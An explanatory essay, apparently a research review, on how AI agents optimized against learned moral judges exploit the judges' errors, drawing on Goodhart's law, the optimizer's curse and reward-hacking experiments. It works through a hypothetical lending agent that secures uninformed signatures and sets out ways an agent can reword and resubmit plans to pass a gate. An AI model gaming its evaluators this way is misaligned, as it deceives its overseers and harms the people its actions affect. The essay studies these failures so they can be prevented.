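# AI agents that optimize against a learned moral judge, and what anti-avoidance law suggests about stopping them

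## What a learned moral judge is, and what it means to optimize against one

A learned moral judge is an AI model that reads a description of conduct and scores how morally acceptable it is. Developers use these scores to train other AI systems, to choose between plans those systems propose, and to block actions that score too low. The agent is the system whose outputs or plans the judge scores. Because the judge learned from a limited set of cases, it makes mistakes, and an agent that needs its approval can come to depend on them. Judge exploitation means gaining approval through the judge's mistakes instead of through conduct the judge's makers would approve of.

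Lawyers and accountants have long optimized against tax codes and accounting standards in a similar way, and legislatures and courts have spent decades trying to stop them. It is unclear how many of the legal remedies would work on AI systems.

Developers train judges because nobody can write out all the rules. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a foolproof specification of unacceptable behavior could require spelling out an exponentially large number of cases. A model that generalizes from examples, or from a few pages of principles, gives an answer even in cases no one foresaw, though that answer may be wrong.

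### How developers build a judge

In the older method, people label short descriptions of conduct as acceptable or unacceptable, and a neural network learns to predict the labels. It can then score cases that nobody has labeled, usually with a probability. Often the labelers instead see two responses, A and B, and pick the better one. The network scores them a and b, and training adjusts the network until the formula 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)) predicts how often people prefer A. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that half of people will prefer A. If a is 2 higher than b, it predicts that about 88 percent will.

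*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed training agents on scores learned this way. The proposal rests on the assumptions that a model can learn what people intend accurately enough, and that, for many tasks, people find it easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behavior. The second assumption holds less well for moral questions, because whether an act was acceptable often depends on facts that the outcome does not show, such as what another person understood at the time.

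The newer method replaces most of the labels with written principles or a rubric (a list of criteria to mark one by one). A developer gives these to a language model, along with the conduct in question, and asks for a verdict. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced a version of this in 2022, called constitutional AI. A model compared pairs of responses against a written principle, and its choices replaced human labels in training. Written principles are easier to inspect and amend than thousands of labels. But the model that applies them learned its sense of words like "consent" and "harm" from its own training, so this kind of judge is also learned and can be wrong about what those words cover.

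### From ETHICS to the model specifications

The first moral judges were classifiers, models that assign fixed labels to inputs. In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 short examples covering justice, duty, virtue, well-being and commonsense morality, and trained language models to predict the labels. A year later Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, which had learned from about 1.7 million human judgments and gave short answers to questions about everyday conduct. Members of the public soon found wordings that flipped its verdicts. Both projects mainly tested how much of ordinary morality a model could predict.

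Written documents came next. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in May 2023 and later replaced it, partly because Claude struggled to apply the guidelines to new situations. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the current version, from January 2026, as a thorough explanation of the company's intentions and the reasons behind them.

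OpenAI published the first draft of its counterpart, the Model Spec, in 2024. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, and a larger rewrite followed on October 29, 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI now puts faithfulness to human intent first and asks the model to understand what people want instead of following instructions literally. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the document. Microsoft published a rulebook in September 2026.

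A constitution or model specification describes good behavior. It becomes a judge when a developer has a model score responses against it. Anthropic and OpenAI both use their documents in training. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution to generate synthetic training data and to rank responses. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company trains its models toward the Spec and evaluates them against it, and announces a suite of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's assertions as possible.

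The choice of examples in these documents matters for judging. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it uses few examples and often sets them near an important decision boundary, where a reader could go either way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the examples added in October have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. If that criticism is right, a judge working from the new text has to guess where the boundary lies in difficult cases, and an agent looking for lenient guesses would try those cases first.

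### Three uses of the score

The first use is as a reward in reinforcement learning. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. Over many rounds, the algorithm looks for the agent with the highest expected value of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on, where each R is the reward at one step and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. (Papers on the subject call the agent's rule for choosing actions its policy, and often call the agent itself the policy.) Bengio and colleagues describe this training as a search over possible policies. When the reward is a moral judge's score, the search favors policies the judge scores highly. The agent can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes without any wish to deceive, because the algorithm reinforces a mistaken high score exactly as it reinforces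 a deserved one.

Some researchers object to putting morality in the reward at all. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues argue in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) that the method assumes the moral quality of an action is a quantity, and that someone must decide how to weigh it against the agent's ordinary task. If the reward is profit plus ten times the moral score, for example, a wrong action that is profitable enough earns more reward than a modestly right one, even if the judge never errs.

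A developer can also leave the agent's training alone and use the judge to choose among candidate plans. The agent drafts, say, fifty plans, the judge scores each, and the system carries out the one with the highest score. This still favors high scores over good conduct when the two differ, and drafting more plans makes it more likely that the judge will overrate one of them.

A judge used as a gate permits an action only if the action's score reaches a threshold. Baum and colleagues designed a similar mechanism, which they call a moral shield. In their example, an agent delivers packages across a narrow bridge in a simulated world where people may stand on the bridge or fall into the water. The agent must wait if a person is on the bridge and rescue anyone who is drowning, and the rescue rule takes priority when it cannot obey both. At each step, the shield determines which rules the agent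 must follow and removes every move that would violate them. The agent then pursues its delivery using the remaining moves. Their design also has a separate "moral judge" that corrects the rules. When the agent breaks an obligation it has not yet learned, the judge tells it what it should have done and why. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, suggests a group of stakeholders for that role, and built a prototype in which a rule-based program stands in for them.

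Bengio and colleagues propose a more cautious gate for powerful agents. It would block an action if the probability of a violation exceeds a set threshold under any plausible interpretation of the safety specification.

An agent gets no extra credit for scoring far above a gate's threshold, which removes one source of pressure to optimize against the judge, but its task creates another. An agent that is rewarded for profit and needs the judge's permission to act does best by finding the most profitable action the judge will approve. If it can resubmit after a refusal, each new attempt continues the search.

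### Proxy score, gold score and reward hacking

The proxy score is the score the agent trains on. The gold score is a better but more expensive measure of the same quality, which the developers keep out of training so that they can check the proxy against it. Without a gold score, the developers could not tell whether a rise in the judge's approval meant that the agent was behaving better or that it had found the judge's weak spots.

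Video games demonstrate this clearly because they have a built-in score. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues in which a model learned from human feedback to rate play in Atari games. The researchers then froze that model and trained a new agent from scratch on its ratings alone. The ratings rose during training while the true game score fell sharply. Moral conduct has no built-in score, so a gold score has to come from something like a panel of people with time and access to the facts, who would still make mistakes, but fewer than the learned model.

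Researchers call what the Atari agent did reward hacking, which means getting more reward than the designers intended by exploiting loopholes in the process that determines it. Leike and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a flaw in the reward function without interfering with the process that computes the reward. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with that process, for instance by altering the code that computes the score. Judge exploitation is a form of reward gaming, because the judge runs as built, on inputs that reach it through the proper channel, and gives the wrong answer.

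Reward hacking is hard to prevent because exploiting a loophole can look like finding a good solution. Leike and colleagues cite Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favor. Developers want agents to find solutions like this, so they cannot simply penalize whatever looks strange. Leike and colleagues write that a better reward model could in principle end reward gaming, but they consider the uncertainty about whether this can work in practice possibly the greatest weakness of their approach.

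### A lending agent

Suppose a company runs an agent that offers small loans through a phone app. The agent earns its reward from interest and fees. Before making each loan, it must send a file on the loan to a moral judge, which returns a score between 0 and 1. The loan goes ahead only if the score is 0.9 or higher.

The judge learned from several thousand past loans that people had labeled. The labelers marked loans acceptable where borrowers had received and signed the terms, and unacceptable where lenders had hidden them. The judge therefore learned that informed consent makes a loan acceptable, which is roughly what its makers wanted. But it learned to recognize informed consent by the disclosure and the signature, because borrowers in its training cases who had received and signed the terms had nearly always understood them.

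Bengio and colleagues describe a similar mix-up in an experiment where an agent learned to collect a coin that always lay at the end of a game level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

The lending agent tries many ways of making offers, and some of them get signatures from borrowers who don't understand the terms. It finds, for example, that people whose rent is due in the morning will scroll through fourteen screens of accurate terms at 1 a.m. and sign at the bottom. The file shows full disclosure and a signature, and the judge returns 0.97, but the borrowers have formally consented with little idea of what they owe. The company could discover this with a gold score, which it gets by having an interviewer phone borrowers a week later and ask them to explain in their own words what they will repay. Calling everyone would cost too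 much, so the company calls one borrower in two hundred and keeps the results out of training.

The agent can vary three things in its search for approval:

- **The act.** The agent changes the loan itself. It might offer a low rate that jumps after the first month, or replace interest with a set of fees. The disclosure lists every term and the borrower agrees to every term, but the total has become harder to work out.
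- **The circumstances.** The loan stays the same, and the agent changes who receives the offer, at what hour, and how many screens stand between the borrower and the money.
- **The description.** The loan, the borrower and the hour all stay the same, and the agent changes the file. "The borrower viewed all fourteen screens and confirmed that they understood" is true, and leaves out that this took forty seconds.

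In symbols, the company cares about G(a, c), the real quality of act a in circumstances c. The judge computes J(d), where d is a description. The agent chooses a, has some influence over c, and in this example writes d.

The distinction matters because a safeguard against one kind of variation can miss the others. If the company has an independent system write the file instead of the agent, misleading summaries stop, but the loan at one in the morning still produces an accurate file with a real signature. Banning rates that jump doesn't prevent lending at that hour either. The kinds of variation also differ in how hard they are for the agent to use. Leike and colleagues note that an agent usually cannot feed a reward model any input it likes, and has to bring about real situations that produce the misleading input. This constrains an agent that varies its acts or circumstances, but an agent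 that writes its own descriptions avoids most of the constraint.

Descriptions affect the verdict so much because moral verdicts rightly depend on context. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* describes a security company that wants fake phishing emails to train its filters. The same emails would do harm if a scammer used them. A judge therefore has to give some weight to the stated purpose, which means that whoever states the purpose can influence the verdict.

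This looks much like creative compliance, the practice of arranging one's affairs to meet the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a corporation that is supposed to maximize profit within the law but may instead hire a large team of lawyers to find legal ways around its taxes. The lending agent has the same incentives. It gains from each approval, faces a test it did not write, and can rearrange the loan, the setting and the paperwork until the loan passes. Each document in the file is genuine, as the documents in a tax scheme often are, but the borrower still does not understand the loan. OpenAI has already written something like an anti-avoidance rule for its models. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 Model Spec discusses at length the need to follow both the letter and the spirit of instructions, and adds that the model should not get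 around a prohibition through delegation or indirect action.

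## How a search selects the judge's mistakes

The lending agent found its one-in-the-morning loans by trying many offers and keeping those that passed. A search like this favors the judge's mistakes even if the judge is right on average and the agent knows nothing about how it works. To see why, write the judge's score as

J = G + E

where G is again the plan's real quality, or true value, and E is the judge's error. A plan can score highly because G is high, because E is high, or through some of both. Picking the plan with the highest J therefore means picking partly for a high E.

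### The optimizer's curse

Suppose three plans each have a true value of 0, and the judge's errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a plan chosen in advance, the average error is 0. But the highest of the three scores averages about 0.85, all of it error. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Economists knew a version of it from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example that if one of ten bidders knows exactly what the item is worth, that bidder wins only when the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions.

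Now suppose the plans differ in true value, and that these values are also normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and independent of the errors. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the best of 1,000 plans scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6 on average. Value and error have the same spread, so on average they contribute equally to the winning score, about 2.3 each.

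The search still helped. A random plan is worth 0 on average, the best-scored of 10 is worth 1.1, the best of 100 is worth 1.8, and the best of 10,000 is worth 2.7. A perfect judge would have found a plan worth 3.24 among the 1,000, so the judge's errors reduced the gain by about 30 percent. A developer who trusts the scores is right to search, but will expect twice the improvement that the search produces.

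*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that this also holds when value and error are correlated, provided both are normal and true value varies more than error. Among the top-scored plans, however, the correlation between score and true value falls toward zero. The judge can still separate good plans from bad ones, but it gets steadily worse at ranking the best.

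A gate has the same weakness, even if the agent submits only one plan. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) quantifies it for AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the ones that measure well. The same calculation can be applied to a gate that passes any score above 0. If a plan's true value is −1 and the judge's error has a standard deviation of 1, the plan passes about 16 percent of the time, and when it does, the judge has overrated it by 1.53 on average. If the agent can reword and resubmit the plan, and each rewording draws a fresh error, it will need about six attempts to get the plan through.

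### Heavy-tailed errors

More search keeps helping in these examples because large errors are so rare under a normal distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows, and light-tailed otherwise. Adult height is light-tailed, since nobody is twice as tall as the average person, while wealth is heavy-tailed.

The table compares an average plan, with a true value of 0, to a good plan, with a true value of 2. It shows how many times more likely the good plan is to score above a given bar. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1. The chance of an error above x is e^(−x) for the exponential tail and 1/x³ (for x above 1) for the power law, which is a heavy-tailed distribution.

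| Bar | Normal error | Exponential tail | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,700 | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 80 million | 7.4 | 2.0 |
| 100 | about 10^86 | 7.4 | 1.06 |

When a search covers more plans, the winner clears a higher bar, which corresponds to a row further down the table. A higher score is stronger evidence of a good plan if the judge's errors are normally distributed. But if they follow a power law, an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 98, so an average plan clears the highest bar almost as often as a good one. Average plans far outnumber good ones, so the winner will usually be an average plan with an enormous error.

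Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for bounded true values in *Whether or Where?*. As the number of tries grows, the winner's true value approaches the best possible if the errors are normally distributed, plateaus if they have exponential tails, and falls back to that of a randomly picked plan if they are heavy-tailed.

True value usually rises before it falls. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) finds that when errors follow a power law, selecting harder on the score first raises true value, then lowers it sharply until the whole gain is lost. The paper estimates that if the score has a correlation of 0.9 with true value, selecting more narrowly than the top 49 percent may already be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1 percent would take a correlation of 0.99995.

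*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the same problem affects an agent that takes any plan above a high threshold. The paper also examines a common safeguard, a penalty for departing from how the model behaved before this training. When the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, the agent can behave as before nearly every time and, once in 10,000 tries, do something the judge overrates by 100,000 points. That adds 10 points to its average score while incurring very little penalty.

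A judge that scores from 0 to 1 cannot overrate a plan by more than 1, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score rules out their catastrophic case. But a bound does not protect a system that picks the top-scored plan. Gui and colleagues point out that this choice depends only on the order of the scores, and squeezing the scores into a narrower range does not change that order. Tests of a bounded judge should therefore check whether the top-scored plans deserve their rank.

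Light tails don't guarantee safety either if the judge is noisier about some plans than others. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the judge scores very good and very bad plans perfectly but makes normally distributed errors, averaging zero, on the plans in between. A search for extreme scores selects in-between plans, because only they can reach such scores. If the judge is noisiest about bad plans, the search can select worse plans than random choice would. Gui and colleagues produced this result in simulation with a judge that still had a ranking accuracy of 83 percent. A moral judge probably makes its largest errors on conduct unlike anything in its training cases, and some of that conduct will be missing from those cases because decent lenders don't do it.

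The evidence on real models is mixed. Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of texts and found that the scores of two open reward models (models trained to predict human preferences) looked mostly light-tailed. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with known correct answers, so they could see which high scores were deserved. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all six involving writing code, the top-scored eighth of the responses was worse than average. With three of those models, picking the top-scored program did worse than picking at random, however few candidates there were. The spread of the scores alone poorly predicted which combinations would fail, so the light tails in the earlier samples are less reassuring. Most of the models held up, but the searches covered at most 32 responses.

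### One flaw in ten thousand

Suppose a judge scores almost every plan correctly but gives one in 10,000 a top mark it doesn't deserve. The chance that N random tries include at least one such plan is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^N, which is 1 percent for 100 tries, 63 percent for 10,000, and 99.995 percent for 100,000. Once such a plan is among the candidates, it outranks every correctly scored plan that got less than the top mark.

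If honest plans can also earn the top mark, the flawed plan only ties with them, and the agent chooses among them on some other basis, which for the lending agent is profit. A loan that passes the judge without the borrower understanding it will often be more profitable, because the lender doesn't have to explain it and it may carry terms that an informed borrower would refuse.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the flaw. The judge is right on 99.99 percent of plans, so a developer who tests it on searches of 100 plans will see good results 99 times in 100. Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw in the top-scoring fraction δ of plans has little effect until the search reaches about 1/δ tries. They therefore warn against assuming that results will keep improving beyond the largest search anyone has tested. In their simulations with the mildest heavy-tailed errors, the search still produced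 steady gains at 512 tries, although in theory those gains must eventually disappear.

Average accuracy is also the wrong measure. When an agent searches 64 plans, the winning plan comes from the top 1 percent of scores about half the time, so the judge's accuracy on the other 99 percent has a limited effect on the outcome.

### Why training gets there sooner

Random sampling draws every plan from the same pool, so the thousandth try is no more likely to find a flaw in the judge than the first. Training changes the pool because new plans build on choices that scored well. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) compare this kind of selection to evolution, where each generation descends from the most successful members of the previous one.

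Suppose the judge errs only when a plan combines four features, such as a late hour, a borrower with rent due, fourteen screens of terms and a signature box at the end. If each appears independently in one plan in ten, all four occur together in one plan in 10,000. But if each feature raises the score a little by itself, training can find the first within about ten tries, make it common, then find the second, and so on. In the ideal case this takes about 40 tries instead of 10,000. Real training moves in smaller steps and needs many more tries, but it also benefits from being able to add the features one at a time.

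The shortcut disappears if three ingredients score no better than none. Training then gets no signal to guide it and can find a working plan only by chance, although it will reinforce that plan once found. Directed search can also find little. Kwa and colleagues used an optimization method to search for texts that one reward model overrated, because sampling explores the extreme tail slowly. After 1,000 rounds, their best text scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, and the language model would almost never have written it.

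### Goodhart's law

People often group these effects under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The best-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this can happen, and all four apply to the lending agent.

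The optimizer's curse is also called regressional Goodhart. Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors, and no choice of measure avoids this entirely.

In extremal Goodhart, the search reaches cases where the measure no longer tracks the goal. If the loans in the judge's training cases had only one or two screens of terms, its training gave it no basis for assessing what a signature means after fourteen screens.

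Causal Goodhart occurs when two things are correlated for a reason that the agent's intervention bypasses. In the lending judge's training cases, borrowers who signed tended to understand the loan because they had read the terms, and getting a signature some other way doesn't produce that understanding. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example, in which a judge may learn to reward length because informative answers tend to be longer, and the agent then writes longer answers that are no better.

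Adversarial Goodhart involves someone with goals of their own. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, a regulator rewards an agent for a high measurement, and the agent finds and changes some factor that was constant or unobserved when the regulator chose the measure. The hour when a loan is signed could be such a factor. If nearly every loan in the training cases was signed during the day, the judge had no chance to learn that the hour matters.

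*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional one seems far from what Goodhart had in mind. The first objection has some force, since Manheim and Garrabrant describe adversaries as working through the other three mechanisms. The distinctions still help in choosing a remedy. For example, more training data of the same kind can reduce random errors, but it doesn't help with circumstances that never occur in the data.

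### Choosing the circumstances

An agent that can choose the circumstances as well as the act has far more combinations to search. Suppose the lending agent has 100 loan designs, and one combination in 10,000 fools the judge. If the agent can vary only the design, the chance that at least one design fools the judge is about 1 percent. If it can also choose among 24 hours, 50 groups of borrowers and 10 screen layouts, it has 1.2 million combinations, and about 120 of them will fool the judge. The true number may be higher, because many of the added combinations are strange and absent from the judge's training data.

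The agent's actions can also change the circumstances. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users gradually come to like whatever it has shown them. They drew 100,000 versions of the algorithm and scored each with a measure that underestimated this drift. Across all versions, the scores had a correlation of 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. The version with the highest score, 61,099, had a true value of 986, while the best version had a true value of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the model very simplified and don't treat it as strong evidence about real systems. It does show that a measure can correlate well with true satisfaction across a population of algorithms and still be badly wrong about the one it ranks first.

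### Correcting the score, and why the correction can fail

The standard remedy for the optimizer's curse is to discount high scores using Bayes' rule. The developer starts with a prior, which is an estimate of how true values are distributed before any scoring, and an error model, which describes how wrong the judge tends to be. Together these give the expected true value for each score. If both are normal and the average plan is worth 0, the expected value is

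score × (variance of true value) / (variance of true value + variance of error)

In the example with 1,000 plans, both variances are 1, so the correction halves the winning score from 4.6 to 2.3, which is right on average. The same plan still wins, because halving every score doesn't change their order. The order can change when the error variance differs between plans. If the variance of true value is still 1, a plan that scores 4 with an error variance of 3 has an expected value of 1, while a plan that scores 3 with an error variance of 0.5 has an expected value of 2. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) recounts that Smith and Winkler proposed a correction of this kind and that another team published a similar one a year later.

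The correction can be inaccurate if its assumptions are wrong. Suppose the developer assumes that true values have a standard deviation of 1, but the actual standard deviation is 0.5. The winner among 1,000 plans will score about 3.6. The correction reduces that to 1.8, but the plan is worth only 0.7 on average.

A wrong error model can do more damage. Suppose a plan scores 20 and the developer believes the errors are normal with a variance of 1. The corrected estimate is 10. If the errors follow the power law from the table, the plan's expected value is about 0.2. The Bayesian method can handle these heavy tails if the developer knows about them, and it would then favor a plan with a more moderate score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) similarly distinguishes regressional Goodhart, which Bayes' rule handles fairly easily, from extremal Goodhart, which is harder to anticipate because the behavior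 changes abruptly as the search gets stronger.

Developers would normally estimate the error model by comparing the judge with a gold score on a sample of cases. The lending company could do this with its phone interviews. But a sample of ordinary loans reveals little about the judge's errors on the unusual ones that a search turns up. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show how large the resulting illusion can be. They simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities, and designed it so that no assignment could beat a random one. A common method, which trains a model to predict employment and uses its predictions both to choose and to evaluate the assignments, reported gains of about 60 percent.

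Bastani and colleagues also prove that the illusion can persist when the predictive model is accurate and well calibrated, and even when a second model, trained on separate data, evaluates the assignments. A second moral judge trained on similar cases could therefore make the same mistakes as the first. Bastani and colleagues favor estimates based on what happened to people whose actual assignments matched the proposed ones. These estimates don't need a model to fill in missing outcomes. For the lending company, that would mean interviewing borrowers who received the loans the agent now prefers.

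Statisticians disagree about how well Bayesian methods can correct estimates that were selected for being the highest. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) acknowledges that Bayesian estimates are arguably most sensitive to the prior after this kind of selection, and proposes a method that depends less on the prior. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* argues that Bayesian fixes are often unrealistic when people understand the uncertainty poorly. Moral judging of novel conduct looks like such a case, because nobody has a reliable count of how often the judge is badly wrong about arrangements no one has tried.

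The problem gets worse if the developer trains the agent on the corrected score. That score also contains an error, which is now largest where the prior or the error model is most wrong. The agent's search will favor those cases just as it favored the original judge's mistakes. This is one reason some researchers would rather not have agents optimize for a judge's approval at all.

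## What happens in training when a language model is the judge

Researchers can measure judge exploitation directly if they have a gold score to compare with the proxy score. Almost all experiments that do this use judges of quality, which score whether an answer is correct, complete or well written. Research on moral judges has mostly tested their verdicts on fixed cases, without training an agent against them.

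### The rise and fall of the gold score

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI made the best-known early measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) instead. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses and supplied the gold score. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels and supplied proxy scores. They then optimized language models against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

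The gold score rose, peaked and then fell as the optimization continued. For the method that keeps the best of n responses, the curve followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is a measure of how far the optimized model has moved from the original, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance the whole gain is gone. The researchers chose this formula after looking at searches of up to 1,000 responses, and it went on to predict the results of searches of up to 60,000.

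Independent, normally distributed errors would not make the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall came from either a different distribution of errors or another form of Goodhart's law.

They also compared agents with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger agent started out better and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. A penalty for moving away from the original model worked only as a way of stopping early. At any given distance, the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it.

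More labels help, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Here M is the number of labeled comparisons and K is the distance the developer lets the agent move (d squared, in the notation above). The smaller term sets the limit. If data is the limit, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 11 percent. Letting the agent move further without adding data risks exploitation.

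### A bias added on purpose

A language model used as a judge has many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one an agent is exploiting or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a bias of their own. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores each answer against a rubric. Another judge looks only for a single irrelevant feature, and the answer earns a bonus if it has that feature:

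training score = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not)

The agent trains on the sum. The researchers track the clean score separately and use it as their gold score.

The agent was Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and both judges ran on the larger Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers used VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and HealthBench, which consists of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They tried four biases on each dataset, favoring particular words, a tone of blessing, self-praise, or a particular format, for a total of eight training runs.

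The agent exploited the bias in six of them. In a typical run, the training score kept climbing while the clean score stalled or fell. The researchers counted exploitation as starting at the first step where the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had each passed a set threshold. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

| Dataset | Bias | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio |
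|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The agent did not exploit the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that it produced blessings and the favored format too rarely in those settings to learn that they raised its reward.

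The odds ratio in the table is above 1 if the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones before any exploitation began, and below 1 if it was less common. Suppose 20 of 100 good answers contain self-praise, which is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 32 of 100 bad answers contain it, the odds are 32 to 68, or 0.47. The odds ratio is then 0.25 divided by 0.47, or 0.53.

In both datasets, the agent exploited the features with higher ratios sooner, probably because training reinforces everything in a successful answer. A feature that often appears in good answers becomes more common, so the agent collects the bonus more often. When a feature appears mostly in bad answers, the bonus has to outweigh the penalty for the bad work. The pattern held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus, but they did only three runs per dataset. No ratio was far above 1, so the evidence that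 agents are slow to find biases toward features of bad work is stronger than the evidence that they are quick to find biases toward features of good work.

The lending company's judge overrates disclosure, which usually accompanies good loans. If the finding carries over to moral judges, an agent would probably find that bias early. The company would have trouble noticing this, because at first the agent's disclosures and the quality of its loans would improve together.

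The agent usually exploited a bias heavily within 100 steps of finding it. The format bias was an exception and spread slowly. Qwen3-4B produced the favored format only 66 percent of the time when the researchers directly asked for it, compared with at least 95 percent for the other features.

Exploiting the judge also made the agent's work worse. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without an added bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bias.

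Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that looks for exploitation in training logs without access to the clean score. It compares answers from early and late in training. Its best version found the onset in all six runs, with errors totaling 120 steps, while monitors that examined each step separately missed the onset in three. These cases were easy in one respect, because each run had only one added bias.

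### Which flaw the agent finds first

An agent can exploit a flaw in a judge only if it sometimes produces the kind of answer that the judge gets wrong. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) predicts which flaws an agent will exploit first by multiplying the rate at which the untrained agent produces a kind of bad answer by the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it. Suppose an agent writes 256 answers per training step. If 1 in 100 is of a kind that the judge accepts 60 percent of the time, the agent collects about 1.5 undeserved rewards per step. If 1 in 1,000 is of another kind that the judge accepts 90 percent of the time, the agent collects about 0.2 per step. The more common kind should take hold first, even though the judge accepts it less often.

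The researchers trained agents on math problems against seven judges. The agents exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 they first exploited the kind of answer with the highest product. The kind with the highest judge error rate was exploited first in only six of those 12 runs.

This helps explain why a judge that does well on ordinary tests can do badly in training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a math judge that developers had fine-tuned for accuracy. After about 450 rounds of training, its scores diverged from those of a stronger model, GPT-4o, whose scores then fell steeply. This did not happen with the version that had not been fine-tuned. Lyu and colleagues tested the same kind of pair on hard problems. One judge was 97.9 percent accurate and the other 93.3 percent. The agent exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in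 only one. The more accurate judge was much more likely to accept certain answers with no mathematical content, which ordinary accuracy tests rarely include.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces each one according to how many standard deviations its score lies above the group's average. An answer gets a boost of about 2.5 if it is the only one of the eight that the judge accepts, but only about 0.35 if it is one of seven. A bad answer that the judge wrongly accepts therefore has the most influence where honest answers usually fail. A moral judge that rejects most honest proposals in some area might create the same conditions there.

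Before these runs, the researchers trained the agent on examples of the relevant kinds of bad answer, because the original agent had produced them only 19 times in 174,760 attempts. Without those examples, the agent did not exploit the judge in 300 training steps.

### A misread rubric and an incomplete one

An agent scored on a rubric can score higher than it should because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 supplied the gold score.

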